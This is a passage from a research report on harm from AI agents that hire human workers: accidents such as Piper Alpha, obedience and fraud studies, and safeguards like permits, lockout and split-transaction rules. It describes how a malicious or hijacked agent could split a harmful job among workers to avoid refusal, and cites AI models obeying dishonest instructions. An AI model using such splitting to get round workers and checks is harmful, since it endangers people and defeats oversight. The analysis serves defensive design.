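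An agent with access to both systems could have noticed the mismatch on 18 September, two days before the final approval and more than three months before the accident. It would have had to work out that the "door" was a plug and that opening it meant taking out four bolts. The team leader on duty at the factory did not realise this at first and thought he was to open an ordinary door with a handle. Current AI models could probably work this out if they had the aircraft's drawings, but a person would still have had to act on the warning.

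On the evening of 19 September, Boeing employees discussing the cabin interior sent one another a photograph of the closed plug that showed three of the four bolt positions empty. They were busy with the interior, and none of them is known to have remarked on the bolts. An agent checking pictures against drawings might have noticed that they were missing.

Agents can lose track of earlier work even though they have no shift changes that would require a handover. Mona, for example, lost track of its orders for the café in Stockholm. To account for a missing valve, an agent needs a lasting record of the equipment's state that it checks before every order.

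People have an advantage over agents when the records are wrong or incomplete. No document on Piper Alpha recorded that the flange was loose, and an agent could have found out only by sending somebody upstairs to look. An agent adds very little protection if it only reads the order and confirms that it is consistent, as UCSF's scanner did.

The agent could also raise too many alarms. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the pairs among 200 open orders, it would produce 199 false warnings, and the supervisor would soon stop reading them.

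How well the analogy with Piper Alpha holds depends partly on whether one agent issues the orders or several do. The platform's workers each had part of the information, but a single agent planning both jobs would have had all of it. Several agents working for different departments or contractors would be in much the same position as the platform's day and night shifts. Boeing and Spirit were divided in this way, since Spirit's staff had no access to the tracking tool where Boeing's staff discussed the repair.

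### What it would take to cause a conflict on purpose

An agent trying to cause such an accident would need to know how the equipment fits together, just as one trying to prevent it would. It would also need to know the equipment's actual condition, much of which nobody had recorded at Piper Alpha. The disaster depended on a loose flange, pump B failing on the one night the valve was off, a handover that didn't mention the valve, and something igniting the gas. Someone who had read both permits could not have predicted all of this.

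The timing would also be hard to control. The Alaska Airlines aircraft had flown without the plug's bolts before the plug came off, and nobody could have predicted from the factory's records which flight that would happen on. At any point before then, a worker might have looked at the plug or asked about the paperwork.

Preventing an accident requires less precision than causing one. If an agent wrongly suspects that two jobs conflict, someone makes an unnecessary trip to check, for example, that a valve is in place. If an agent planning harm guesses wrong, its attempt fails, and it may leave a trail of odd work orders. Prevention loses some of this advantage if the harmful agent can try many times without anyone noticing, or if it can change the equipment records as well as read them. An agent that only looks for conflicts doesn't need permission to edit anything, so its owner can withhold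 that permission with little downside.

A conflict can happen by accident without any of this knowledge. The operators on Piper Alpha caused one because they did not know about the valve, and an agent could do the same if it schedules work without knowing which machines depend on each other.

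## Whether workers notice and object

The worker who carries out a harmful order, such as restarting a pump or moving a shelf, is often the last person who can prevent the harm, and is usually standing next to the equipment. To prevent it, the worker has to notice that something is wrong and then act on it. Psychologists have studied both steps since the 1960s, mostly with human bosses, and their results have ranged from near-total obedience to near-total refusal. The differences between the experiments are more useful than any single obedience rate.

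### An overdose ordered by telephone

In a study published in 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested nurses on real hospital wards. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, and hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order.

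Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to carry out the order. The drug was actually a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed the overdose. The others said they had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. A larger warning on the box might have helped the nurses who didn't notice the overdose, but probably not those who noticed it and trusted the doctor.

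Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This group was mostly students and had no impatient doctor on the phone, so comparing their answers with what the nurses in the experiment did can't show exactly how much people overestimate their willingness to refuse. Employers still have good reason not to rely on workers' assurances that they would speak up.

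In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses, gave the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and asked for an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two prepared to give the dose.

Both samples are small, but a fall in compliance from 21 of 22 nurses to 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues together, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The familiar drug seems a likely candidate, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient can recognize the danger without help.

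More recent simulations fall between these results. Simply Psychology reports that in a study by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams practising the resuscitation of a child, and 24 teams followed it. In a study by Violato and colleagues (2022), 38 of 59 students directly challenged a supposed senior anaesthetist who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Speaking up may be easier than refusing an order, but about a third of the students still did not do so directly.

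### Instructions from machines

A person might be warier of a machine than of a doctor. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this with a robot and a fake fire. They asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several, it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

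The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette said all of them followed it, no matter how badly it had performed before.

The claim that "all" the volunteers followed the robot cannot apply to every version of the experiment, because the institute also reports that volunteers began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The main result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the robot was pointing to a real exit and some volunteers may have guessed that the smoke was part of the study. Those who headed for the blocked room are better evidence of misplaced trust, since they could see the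 furniture in the way.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but an experiment from December 2025 suggests that a machine can have some authority without any emergency. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins that disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep ten cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which would cost them 12 coins, or $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt nobody.

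Of the participants who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% of those who learned that another person had chosen it. On average, participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant, and Suri and colleagues had expected them to obey ChatGPT less.

People in paid studies may follow rules partly because that is what they came to do, and the rule in this experiment was harmless. So the experiment shows that telling people an AI made the decision does little to break their habit of following instructions, but it can't show whether they would carry out a harmful order from an AI as readily as one from a person.

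*When Humans Obey AI*, a study of why people defer to AI systems, tested something closer to a harmful order. In its last experiment, a chatbot running on GPT-4o told participants to cheat in a game of dice. Those who had scored higher on a questionnaire about accepting AI as an authority cheated more. Workers on a task platform choose their own jobs, so the people who accept a strange listing from an AI agent are probably those who mind such instructions least.

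Many workers will follow an AI system simply because they expect it to be right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions with the help of a model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They evidently had some ability to spot wrong suggestions, but they still accepted most of them, so their review was a poor check on the model's errors.

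### Refusing to cheat

The best recent evidence that people do resist comes from a study of dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked some participants to write instructions for reporting a series of die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. Another 975 people received the instructions and earned more if they followed them.

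Almost everyone followed the honest instructions. When told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, many people refused and reported the true numbers. Across this task and a second one about evading tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while four AI models carried out about 60% to 95%.

The sums were small, and a person who needs the money for rent might act differently. But the participants gave up some pay to disobey a stranger who would never meet them, which is evidence against the assumption that hired workers will do whatever they're told.

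Together, the coin experiment and Köbis and colleagues' study suggest that most people follow an instruction that seems pointless, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, but many refuse one that is plainly dishonest. The public's protection therefore depends on the worker being able to see the wrong. People in Köbis and colleagues' study could compare the true die roll with the false report, but a mover with a single work order can't make that kind of comparison.

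### The strip-search calls

Workers who see that an order is wrong may still carry it out. Between 1994 and 2004, a caller pretending to be a police officer persuaded staff at fast-food restaurants to strip-search people. The hoax succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to a Kentucky appeals court's ruling in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Acree, 2009).

In April 2004, the caller told an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that an employee had stolen a purse. The manager took the clothes of an 18-year-old woman who had just finished her shift and kept her in the office for more than three hours. On the caller's orders, the manager brought in her own fiancé to watch the young woman, and he sexually assaulted her while the caller gave him instructions. The young woman objected throughout and asked to leave.

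Two other employees reacted differently. A cook whom the manager had asked to sit in the office spoke to the caller for a few minutes, told the manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to the kitchen. He did nothing more, and the assault happened afterwards. Later a maintenance worker took the phone, and he and several colleagues realized the call was a fraud and ended it.

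Both men came in partway through and saw the whole scene at once, whereas the manager had reached that point in a series of small steps. That may have helped them refuse, although it didn't help the fiancé, who also came in late. Both men refused, but the cook only kept himself out of it, while the maintenance worker and his colleagues stopped it.

The expert witnesses agreed that people have a strong instinct to obey an apparent authority. The thirty cases don't show how strong it is, because they include only the hoaxes that succeeded, and nobody knows how many managers hung up. McDonald's lawyers had records of the earlier hoaxes, but the company chose not to warn its restaurants. The court concluded that the evidence supported a finding that a warning or proper training would have prevented the later hoaxes.

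### A prank at an airport

In February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and put a liquid nerve agent on his face. He died soon afterwards. Both women said that men they knew had hired them to play pranks on strangers for a video show, and that they thought this was another prank.

Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, arguing that they knew what they were doing. In 2019 they dropped the charge against one and accepted the other's guilty plea to a lesser offence, so the trial never reached a verdict on what the women had believed.

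If the account given by the women at the airport is true, the strip-search cases offer little guidance here. Anyone in that restaurant office could see a frightened teenager without her clothes. The women would have seen a silly and rather rude joke, which a person with ordinary scruples might well agree to play. Knowing what the liquid contained would have stopped them, but they couldn't tell by looking at it.

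### Honest drivers and stolen freight

Cargo theft provides many more cases, and they look more like ordinary work orders. Criminals posing as a legitimate business give a trucking company the paperwork for what appears to be a normal delivery. The company accepts the job, and its driver takes the goods to the address on the paperwork, which the criminals control.

Adam Blanchard, who runs a trucking company and a freight brokerage in Texas, described such a case to the US Senate in *Statement of Adam Blanchard* (Blanchard, 2025). Somebody stole his brokerage's identity and hired carriers in its name. Truckloads of Red Bull went to suspicious warehouses in California. He heard from angry trucking companies that wanted payment for loads his firm had never arranged, so at least some of the carriers seem to have discovered the fraud only when nobody paid them.

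The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) mentions "partially unwitting drivers" among the people who move the stolen goods. It puts losses from all kinds of cargo theft in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. Police chiefs told the Senate Commerce Committee that fraud and deception account for 33% of the thefts reported to CargoNet, an industry database. That share includes thieves who pose as drivers, so neither figure shows how many honest drivers have delivered goods to criminals.

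These carriers have strong reasons to be careful. In testimony quoted in The Trucker's *Grand theft cargo*, a representative of independent truckers said that carriers are usually held responsible for cargo lost to fraud, and that several members had lost their businesses after a single case. But drivers' expertise in loading, roads and brakes doesn't help them detect the fraud, because nothing is wrong with any of those. The fraud is in who sent the order, which the driver knows only from the documents.

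Freight theft is the closest of these cases to a harmful work order from an AI agent, because the worker has no personal tie to the client, receives a routine job and does it properly. It also shows that deceived workers can do serious damage without anyone weakening their moral objections.

### What makes refusal more likely

The baristas in Stockholm who wouldn't heat Mona's eggs could picture what would happen. Workers are probably most likely to refuse when they can see the danger and understand the job. But a stranger hired for an afternoon, for example, may see a valve wheel and have no idea what it does.

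Professional training only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions with labels from an AI system. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes. The tutors were wrong far too often to be a reliable check on the system.

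Colleagues can help workers catch bad orders, but this safeguard is weaker when people are busy. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to one another, and it took several McDonald's employees to expose the caller. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses say they check doctors' orders in pairs but skip the second check and rely on routine when the ward is busy. Similarly, the nurse at UCSF didn't get a second opinion because the head nurse had no time.

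Being able to discuss an order may matter, since merely watching someone else refuse seems to have little effect. In Stanley Milgram's classic obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they thought were electric shocks. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a later version by Jerry Burger, in which 70% of participants were willing to go on past 150 volts. Those who had just seen another person refuse obeyed as often as those who had not.

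A worker hired through an app normally has nobody to ask but the client. If the client is an AI agent with a wrong floor plan, it will use the same plan to answer the worker's questions.

The evidence on whether time pressure stops workers from objecting is mixed. Dr Smith was in a desperate hurry, and Robinette's volunteers faced smoke in the hallway, but neither experiment had a calm version for comparison, so the effect of urgency can't be isolated. In Violato's study, the students with more to think about challenged the doctor more often, which the researchers had not expected. The nurses' own accounts of busy wards are still a good reason to worry that a technician with nine jobs left at four o'clock may not question a work order.

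Rank has a more consistent effect on whether workers object. Simply Psychology cites a review of 11 studies, covering 504 healthcare workers, which found that hierarchies discourage people from raising safety concerns. The nurses in Hofling's study said that doctors became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused a telephoned order. Workers therefore need a right to stop a job even if doing so irritates the boss, and they need to be able to afford to use it.

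Task platforms make it hard for workers to refuse harmful work. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) examines crowdworkers who are exposed to disturbing material while helping to make AI systems safer. They wanted to be able to stop or skip the harmful parts, but felt that the task and the platform prevented them. Some workers and task designers favoured partial payment for people who leave early. Designers also feared that higher pay could draw people into work they would otherwise avoid. Payment for leaving matters in physical jobs too, because a mover who has driven forty minutes to a job loses money by refusing it if the platform pays nothing.

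Finally, a worker who knows who is asking can call back and check. A call would have ended the police hoax and most of the freight frauds. Only one of Hofling's nurses asked who Dr Smith was, and workers on RentAHuman can't reliably tell who is asking. But confirming who sent an order doesn't show whether the order is a mistake. If a real manager's agent orders the wrong door closed, a call to the office will only confirm that the order is genuine.

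### When each worker sees one part

Most of these safeguards depend on something in the job looking wrong. The mover who blocks the north door doesn't know that a locksmith is about to close the south one, and a colleague wouldn't see any danger either. Even with the right to stop work, full pay for leaving and plenty of time to think, the mover would have no reason to object.

Splitting a job also brings in more people who might notice the problem. How much this helps depends on the number of workers and how likely each is to notice the problem and stop it. If each of *n* workers has a chance *p* of doing so, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

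Suppose one person asked to do a whole job would stop it 60% of the time, roughly the lowest refusal rate that Köbis and colleagues found for complete cheating. If the job is split among ten people who each have a 2% chance of recognizing its purpose and stopping it, the chance that anyone stops it falls to 18%. The 2% is invented for illustration, and no experiment has measured it. At that rate, it would take about 45 workers to reach 60%. If the parts still look odd and each worker's chance is 10%, ten workers have a 65% chance of stopping the job, slightly higher than the one person's. So splitting a job makes it less likely to be stopped only if the split hides the purpose well.

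The formula also overstates how much protection workers provide, because it counts every refused job as stopped. On a task platform, the agent can offer the job to somebody else. Even if 75% of people would turn a job down, the chance that at least one of eight will accept it is about 90%. A refusal that the worker keeps private, like the cook's, protects hardly anyone but the worker. It helps the public only if it reaches someone who can withdraw the order and check the client's other requests.

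None of the experiments directly tested how people respond to a wrong they can't see. Participants could have seen the wrong if they had looked, because in Hofling's study the box showed that the dose was too high, and in Köbis's the lie was in the instruction. The closest evidence comes from the freight thefts, in which the drivers couldn't see the wrong and delivered the goods.

Workers are more likely to notice and object when the conflict between their orders is an accident. Someone who splits a job on purpose wants to keep the workers apart, but an employer whose agent has made a mistake loses nothing by telling each worker what else is happening nearby. If the locksmith's order mentions that a shelf will be in front of the north door that night, the locksmith has a reason to ask how people will get out.

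## Checks that compare many jobs

An employer can warn the locksmith about the shelf only if someone has compared the two orders. An ordinary review covers one order at a time, so it never makes this comparison. Industries with dangerous equipment have checks that compare jobs, or that make the comparison unnecessary. Banks and chemical sellers have had to go further, because some of their customers split transactions on purpose. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from audits and surveys, and very little of it compares accidents before and after a check is introduced.

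### What a review of one order can catch

A single-job review judges each work order by its own content. It takes little effort and catches some harmful orders. A reviewer with a correct floor plan will reject an order to put a shelf across the only exit, and seven simple text rules flagged much of the crude fraud on RentAHuman, at least among listings that Mehta and Deshkumar had already labelled.

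A check that reads only the mover's order can't catch the problem with the two doors, because the order is the same whether or not the south door is in use. A ban on blocking doors would prevent the accident, but it would also stop every delivery that needs ten minutes in a doorway, and staff would soon stop asking for permission.

RentAHuman's data include a small example of what grouping listings can reveal. A system called GroundAssist posted at least seven listings that asked workers to phone a public library and send structured answers to a web address. One such call is unremarkable, but several listings with similar instructions and the same kind of return address suggest a program that collects facts through people. Mehta and Deshkumar count two API keys behind the system, so a check of only one key's listings might have missed part of the activity. Nothing indicates that the library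 was harmed.

### A shared register of permits

On a site with dangerous equipment, the natural place to compare jobs is the desk where staff issue permits to work. In *Why are permit to work systems important?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises employers to display all current permits together, so that staff can check which equipment is under maintenance, and to link permits for jobs that overlap or depend on one another. On Piper Alpha, such a link would have led anyone who looked up the pump's permit to the permit for the missing valve.

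For the stock room, the register would need to list each job's place, its start and end times, and the safeguard it removes. The mover's entry would be "north door, blocked, 18:00 to 08:00". When the locksmith's order arrived, the person issuing permits would check the room's entries, see that one of its two exits was already blocked, and hold the order until morning. Recording the safeguard is important because, if the register listed only "move shelf" and "change lock", the issuer would have to work out that both jobs close an exit.

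Real permit systems have often failed to check how jobs affect each other. *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) drew on 50 interviews with fitters, supervisors and managers at 19 small and medium-sized chemical companies. In 70% of the responses, the permits did not deal with interactions between jobs. Only 20% of the companies had a place on the form for identifying hazards, so issuers often did this mentally. Some permits gave the location as "east side of building B" or the job as "maintenance work", which is too vague to compare with other jobs.

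Permits also stayed open after the work ended. Seventeen of the companies expected workers to hand the permit back, but workers frequently didn't, and some fitters went home with permits in their pockets. A register based on these permits would list finished jobs as open, and a supervisor who sees enough of those entries will learn to ignore them. About a third of the people in the survey had received no permit training.

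The survey is small and thirty years old. Most of the companies issued fewer than four permits a day, so a supervisor could probably keep the day's jobs in mind anyway. But larger, newer sites have similar problems. In *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*, the regulator NOPSEMA calls weaknesses in planning, permits, isolations and the coordination of simultaneous work "a critical vulnerability across offshore operations". It issued eight safety improvement notices in 2025, on subjects including permits. NOPSEMA bases its view largely on incident investigations, from which it can learn why permits failed but not how often they work.

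Employers can't solve this by demanding more permits. Five of the companies in the British survey required a permit for every job, even changing a light bulb, and Riley and Weyman thought this discredited the whole system. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the chemical engineers' professional body, also warns against unnecessary permits. An AI agent that files hundreds of small orders would add to the problem if each needed a permit.

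Software can search a register faster than a person can read a board, but the employer should not let an agent issue permits for its own orders. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists unauthorised staff performing permit functions among the failings that could lead to a major hazard, and an agent with too many permissions would be a new example of this.

Even a perfect register of open permits has no entry for a job that an agent has cancelled. To find a cancelled safety valve test, somebody has to compare the work that was due with the work that technicians finished, and ask about every gap. A computer can easily do the comparison, since each due job needs only one match. But the comparison won't find a job that was falsely closed, because that job is recorded as finished.

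### Locks that only their owners remove

A lock can prevent a conflict between two jobs without anyone comparing them. Rule 1910.147 of the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), requires isolation during maintenance on machines that could hurt employees by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. Workers shut the machine down, cut it off from its energy supply and padlock the switch or valve so that nobody can turn it back on. According to a summary in the trade magazine ISHN, *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147*, each lock must identify its user, and normally only the employee who fitted it may remove it. Employers must also inspect their isolation procedures at least once a year.

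When several people work on one machine, they can use a lock box. A supervisor locks every switch and valve and puts the keys in the box, and each worker then adds a personal padlock to the lid. Nobody can reach the keys until every worker has removed their padlock. The IChemE Safety Centre also describes a lockable board that links the paperwork to the physical locks by holding the permits together with the keys to lock boxes.

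Suppose an agent sends one technician to replace a pump's bearing and another to start the pump an hour later. The agent may have forgotten the first order, somebody may have tricked it into sending the second, or its user may want to injure the first technician. In each case, the pump stays off because the second technician finds a padlock with the first technician's name on it.

A field marked "isolated" in a maintenance system doesn't protect workers the way a lock does, because an agent with permission to edit the record can change it. A warning tag on the switch is better, but *Lockout Tagout FAQs*, from the supplier AccuformNMC, notes that tags are easier to remove than locks and protect workers less. OSHA's rule also has an exception for removing another employee's lock. An order to cut off a padlock can look like any other job in the queue, so employers should leave that decision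 to a person on site who has found out where the lock's owner is.

Personal locks work best when a job ends within one shift. If a worker takes their lock home before the job is finished, something else has to keep the machine isolated overnight. On Piper Alpha, a second lock on pump A's isolation, labelled for the valve job, would probably have led the night shift to find out why it was there.

A lock also protects people only from the energy it isolates. It doesn't protect them from a blocked fire exit or, once it is removed, from a flange left loose.

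### Changes to the plant itself

Some jobs alter a site so that its old drawings are no longer accurate and can mislead anyone who relies on them. Employers handle these jobs through a procedure called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, materials or operating procedures, the employer has someone assess how the change will affect safety, and a person with authority approves the change. OSHA requires this under another rule, 1910.119, for processes that use large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. The requirement doesn't apply if workers replace a part with an equivalent one. The employer must also tell the affected workers before the changed process starts, and update the safety information.

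This procedure would have prevented the honest mistake with the shelf. If the manager had made correcting the floor plan a condition of approving the renovation, the agent would have known about the new exit.

Management of change is less useful for jobs that leave everything as it was, including most repairs. It also depends on somebody recognising a change. OEDigital's *NOPSEMA Safety Bulletin Highlights Risks in Offshore Lifting* reports that NOPSEMA reviewed five years of offshore lifting incidents, and that one of the common contributors was a failure to recognise how much a change affected the risks. Several of NOPSEMA's improvement notices in 2025 also concerned such safety systems, including management of change. People don't ask for a review of a change they consider trivial, and an AI agent working from a job description may be no better at telling which changes are trivial.

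### A second person before and after the job

Accountants have long held that the person who requests a payment should not approve it. Under the same rule, an agent could write an order for the pump, but somebody else would have to approve it. A second copy of the same AI model, reading the same floor plan, would provide little independent review. Maintenance systems can allow one account to both write and approve orders, so an employer has to separate those permissions, whether or not the law requires it.

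Separation is the most direct remedy for an agent that exceeds its authority, and it gives people a chance to stop a hijacked one. It helps much less when an instruction is split across several orders, because the approver usually sees one ordinary order at a time. The approver would be more likely to notice the split if the approval screen also listed the other open jobs nearby.

A second signature also takes time. Delay was by far the most frequent complaint in Riley and Weyman's survey, at 40%, and workers often couldn't find the person who was supposed to sign. Riley and Weyman mention permits "catching up" with work that had already begun, which is too late to stop an unsafe job from starting.

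An independent inspection before restart looks at the equipment itself. *Human Factors Issues in Control of Work Systems* (2025), by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes a similar check for the start of a job. Someone independent may confirm the isolation, and the operators may show the maintenance team the state of the system and keep monitoring it, for instance for gas. Before restart, an inspector would look for problems left by the work, such as a missing valve or an untested flange.

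The inspector doesn't have to work out who ordered what, so inspection is a strong check on jobs that are dangerous only together. It also works when workers depart from the order. In the British survey, 35% of fitters said they would probably carry on and do what was needed if they were unsure about a permit or the work, so the paperwork may describe a different job from the one they did.

But the inspector has to examine the physical work. At Boeing, the final inspection checked the signatures but not the bolts. The inspection must also cover everything the restart depends on, which on Piper Alpha included a flange on the floor above the pump. Neither Riley and Weyman nor NOPSEMA measures how many accidents such inspections prevent, so the case for them rests mainly on accidents in which nobody inspected the equipment.

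### Limits on what one requester may order

An employer can limit how much an agent may spend, how many orders it may have open and which equipment it may touch. These limits reduce the damage a hijacked or overreaching agent can do before anyone notices a problem.

A cap on the number of orders does little to stop an agent from closing both doors, since that takes only two orders. A more useful limit would apply to safeguards, for example by barring any requester from having more than one exit or alarm in the same area out of service at once. The agent could still order both jobs, but the locksmith would have to wait until the shelf was removed.

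Even this fails if two agents in different departments each close one door. The employer then has to set the limit for the room, so that it applies to everyone who orders work there, and someone has to record which doors are in use. Software can also monitor an AI agent's whole task history for orders that make sense only in combination.

### How US banks add up cash

Banks have decades of experience with people who split one large transaction into small ones. US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a threshold that dates from 1972. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, the Treasury added a requirement in 1987 to count related transactions together, because people were splitting transactions to avoid the reports.

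The current US federal rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats several transactions as one if a bank knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that either the cash received or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as part of the bank.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies this to a case much like the two doors. A customer gives $7,000 to one agent of a money transfer company and another $7,000 to a different agent of the company on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both, so it must file a report, whether the money goes to one recipient or two. The agents are in the same position as the mover and the locksmith, and the rule puts the duty to report on the only party that can see both transactions.

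The comparison is easy for a bank because it can add two payments of $7,000 to get $14,000, whatever they are for. Work orders have no common unit, so someone comparing them has to know what each job does to the building. Timing also matters more for work orders. A bank can accept the cash and file its report later, but a report that two doors are closed is of little use once people are trapped.

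Cash reporting also produces far more reports than people read. Institutions filed 20.5 million currency reports and 4.7 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that law enforcement agencies using FinCEN's main portal had opened about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This percentage doesn't measure false alarms, since an unopened report may concern a criminal and an opened one may concern an honest shopkeeper. If the reporting threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer currency reports each year.

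The IRS, the US tax agency, says that the main subject appeared in currency reports in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year. That doesn't show that the reports exposed the crime, because any business that handles a lot of cash will appear in them. Only 11.7% of the investigations began directly with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both kinds of report. The filings seem to help more often when investigators already have a suspect. A log of old work orders might likewise be most useful after an accident, unless somebody designs it to stop harmful jobs before they start.

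Combining records can make them harder to understand. One large bank told GAO that it had to divide reports with more than 750 parties by region. Some officials said that large combined reports could mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. If a factory combined every order in a building into one alert, the supervisor would have the same trouble finding the two orders that mattered.

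A bank can also combine only the information it has. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed recorded who handed over the cash for every transaction or for those of $500 or more, while others did so only above $10,000, so two banks could have different information about the same customer on the same day. A maintenance system will have similar gaps if it records who ordered large jobs but not small ones.

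The aggregation rule applies within one institution, so two unrelated banks have no duty under it to add their customers' cash together, and neither can normally see the other's records. FinCEN receives reports from both, but its database does not contain the smaller transactions that neither bank reported. The separate duty to report suspicious activity narrows this gap because it covers transactions that appear deliberately split, but it does not close it. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* reports that FinCEN acknowledged in a 2026 proposed rule that no institution can detect every potentially illicit transaction.

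Maintenance has the same problem wherever contractors keep their own records. If the mover works for one firm and the locksmith for another, each firm's records may show nothing suspicious. The building's owner could require both firms to enter their jobs in one register, and would then see all the jobs together, much as the money transfer company sees what both of its agents do.

### Suspicious chemical purchases in the EU

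In the European Union, members of the public may not buy the most restricted chemicals that could be used to make explosives without a licence. For these and some other explosive ingredients, Regulation 2019/1148 requires sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who can't explain the intended use, or who wants quantities or combinations unusual for a legitimate purpose.

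This is a cross-job check because it covers combinations of products, each of which might be unremarkable alone. Unlike the cash rule, it sets no total that triggers a report, so sellers must use judgement. This should spare the authorities millions of routine reports, but honest customers may also be vague about their projects, and a busy shop assistant may not stop to consider the purchase. The regulation sets no acceptable rate of false alarms, and outsiders have little basis for estimating the actual rate.

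Comparing jobs is also difficult when purchases are spread across separate firms, because a seller who sees one ordinary purchase has nothing to report. The national contact point can connect reports from different sellers, but only if some of them notice something odd and report it.

An employer could combine the two approaches for work orders by automatically recording every job that takes a safeguard out of service, however small, and asking people to report anything else that seems strange. The automatic records would include the jobs on the two doors, which people wouldn't report because neither job seems strange.

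### How many alarms a comparison produces

Suppose a large site issues 1,000 work orders a week and software compares every order with every other. The number of pairs is 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500. If the software wrongly flags 1% of them, people have to sort through 4,995 false alarms to find any real conflicts. At five minutes each, that takes about 416 hours a week, the work of about ten full-time employees.

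Now suppose the orders are spread evenly over 200 assets, such as pumps and doors, so that each asset has five orders, which make ten pairs. If the software compares only orders on the same asset, it checks 2,000 pairs and wrongly flags 20, which one person can review in under two hours. The software could also check every group of three orders on the same asset, since there are only 2,000 such groups, compared with about 166 million groups of three across the whole site.

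The narrower comparison covers only 0.4% of the pairs and misses any conflict between separate assets, such as the two doors. On Piper Alpha, it would have caught the conflict if the records listed the relief valve as part of pump A, but not if the valve had its own asset number. It would also miss a job left over from the previous week, unless the software included all open orders.

A compromise is to compare orders on assets that are connected, such as a pump and its valve or two exits from one room. If each asset has links to four others, there are 400 linked pairs of assets, each with 25 pairs of orders to compare. Together with the orders on the same asset, that makes 12,000 comparisons and 120 false alarms, which take ten hours to review. That much review seems reasonable on a dangerous site. But someone has to enter the links first, and if a link is missing, the software skips those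 comparisons without showing that it did.

The software could instead compare each new order with a current record of the equipment's state. That would take only 1,000 comparisons a week, one per order, and produce ten false alarms at the same rate. If the record already listed the north door as blocked, the software wouldn't need to find the mover's old order. However, the check would be wrong whenever the record was wrong. For example, it would treat a blocked door as open if nobody had reported the blockage.

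The 1% is an assumption, and real software could do much better or worse. Employers can also first check the equipment where a conflict would be most dangerous, and check the rest only if they have time.

### Which controls address which origin

The table ranks the controls by how many of the four origins of a harmful order they address and how well. The ratings are judgements based on how each control works, since no study has compared the controls on orders from AI agents.

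| Control | Malicious user | Agent exceeds authority | Honest mistake | Hijacked agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation with personal locks | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Someone fitting the lock and leaving it on |
| 2. Independent inspection before restart | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | An inspector who looks at the equipment |
| 3. Shared permit register | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Complete and truthful entries |
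| 4. Management of change | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Someone recognising the change |
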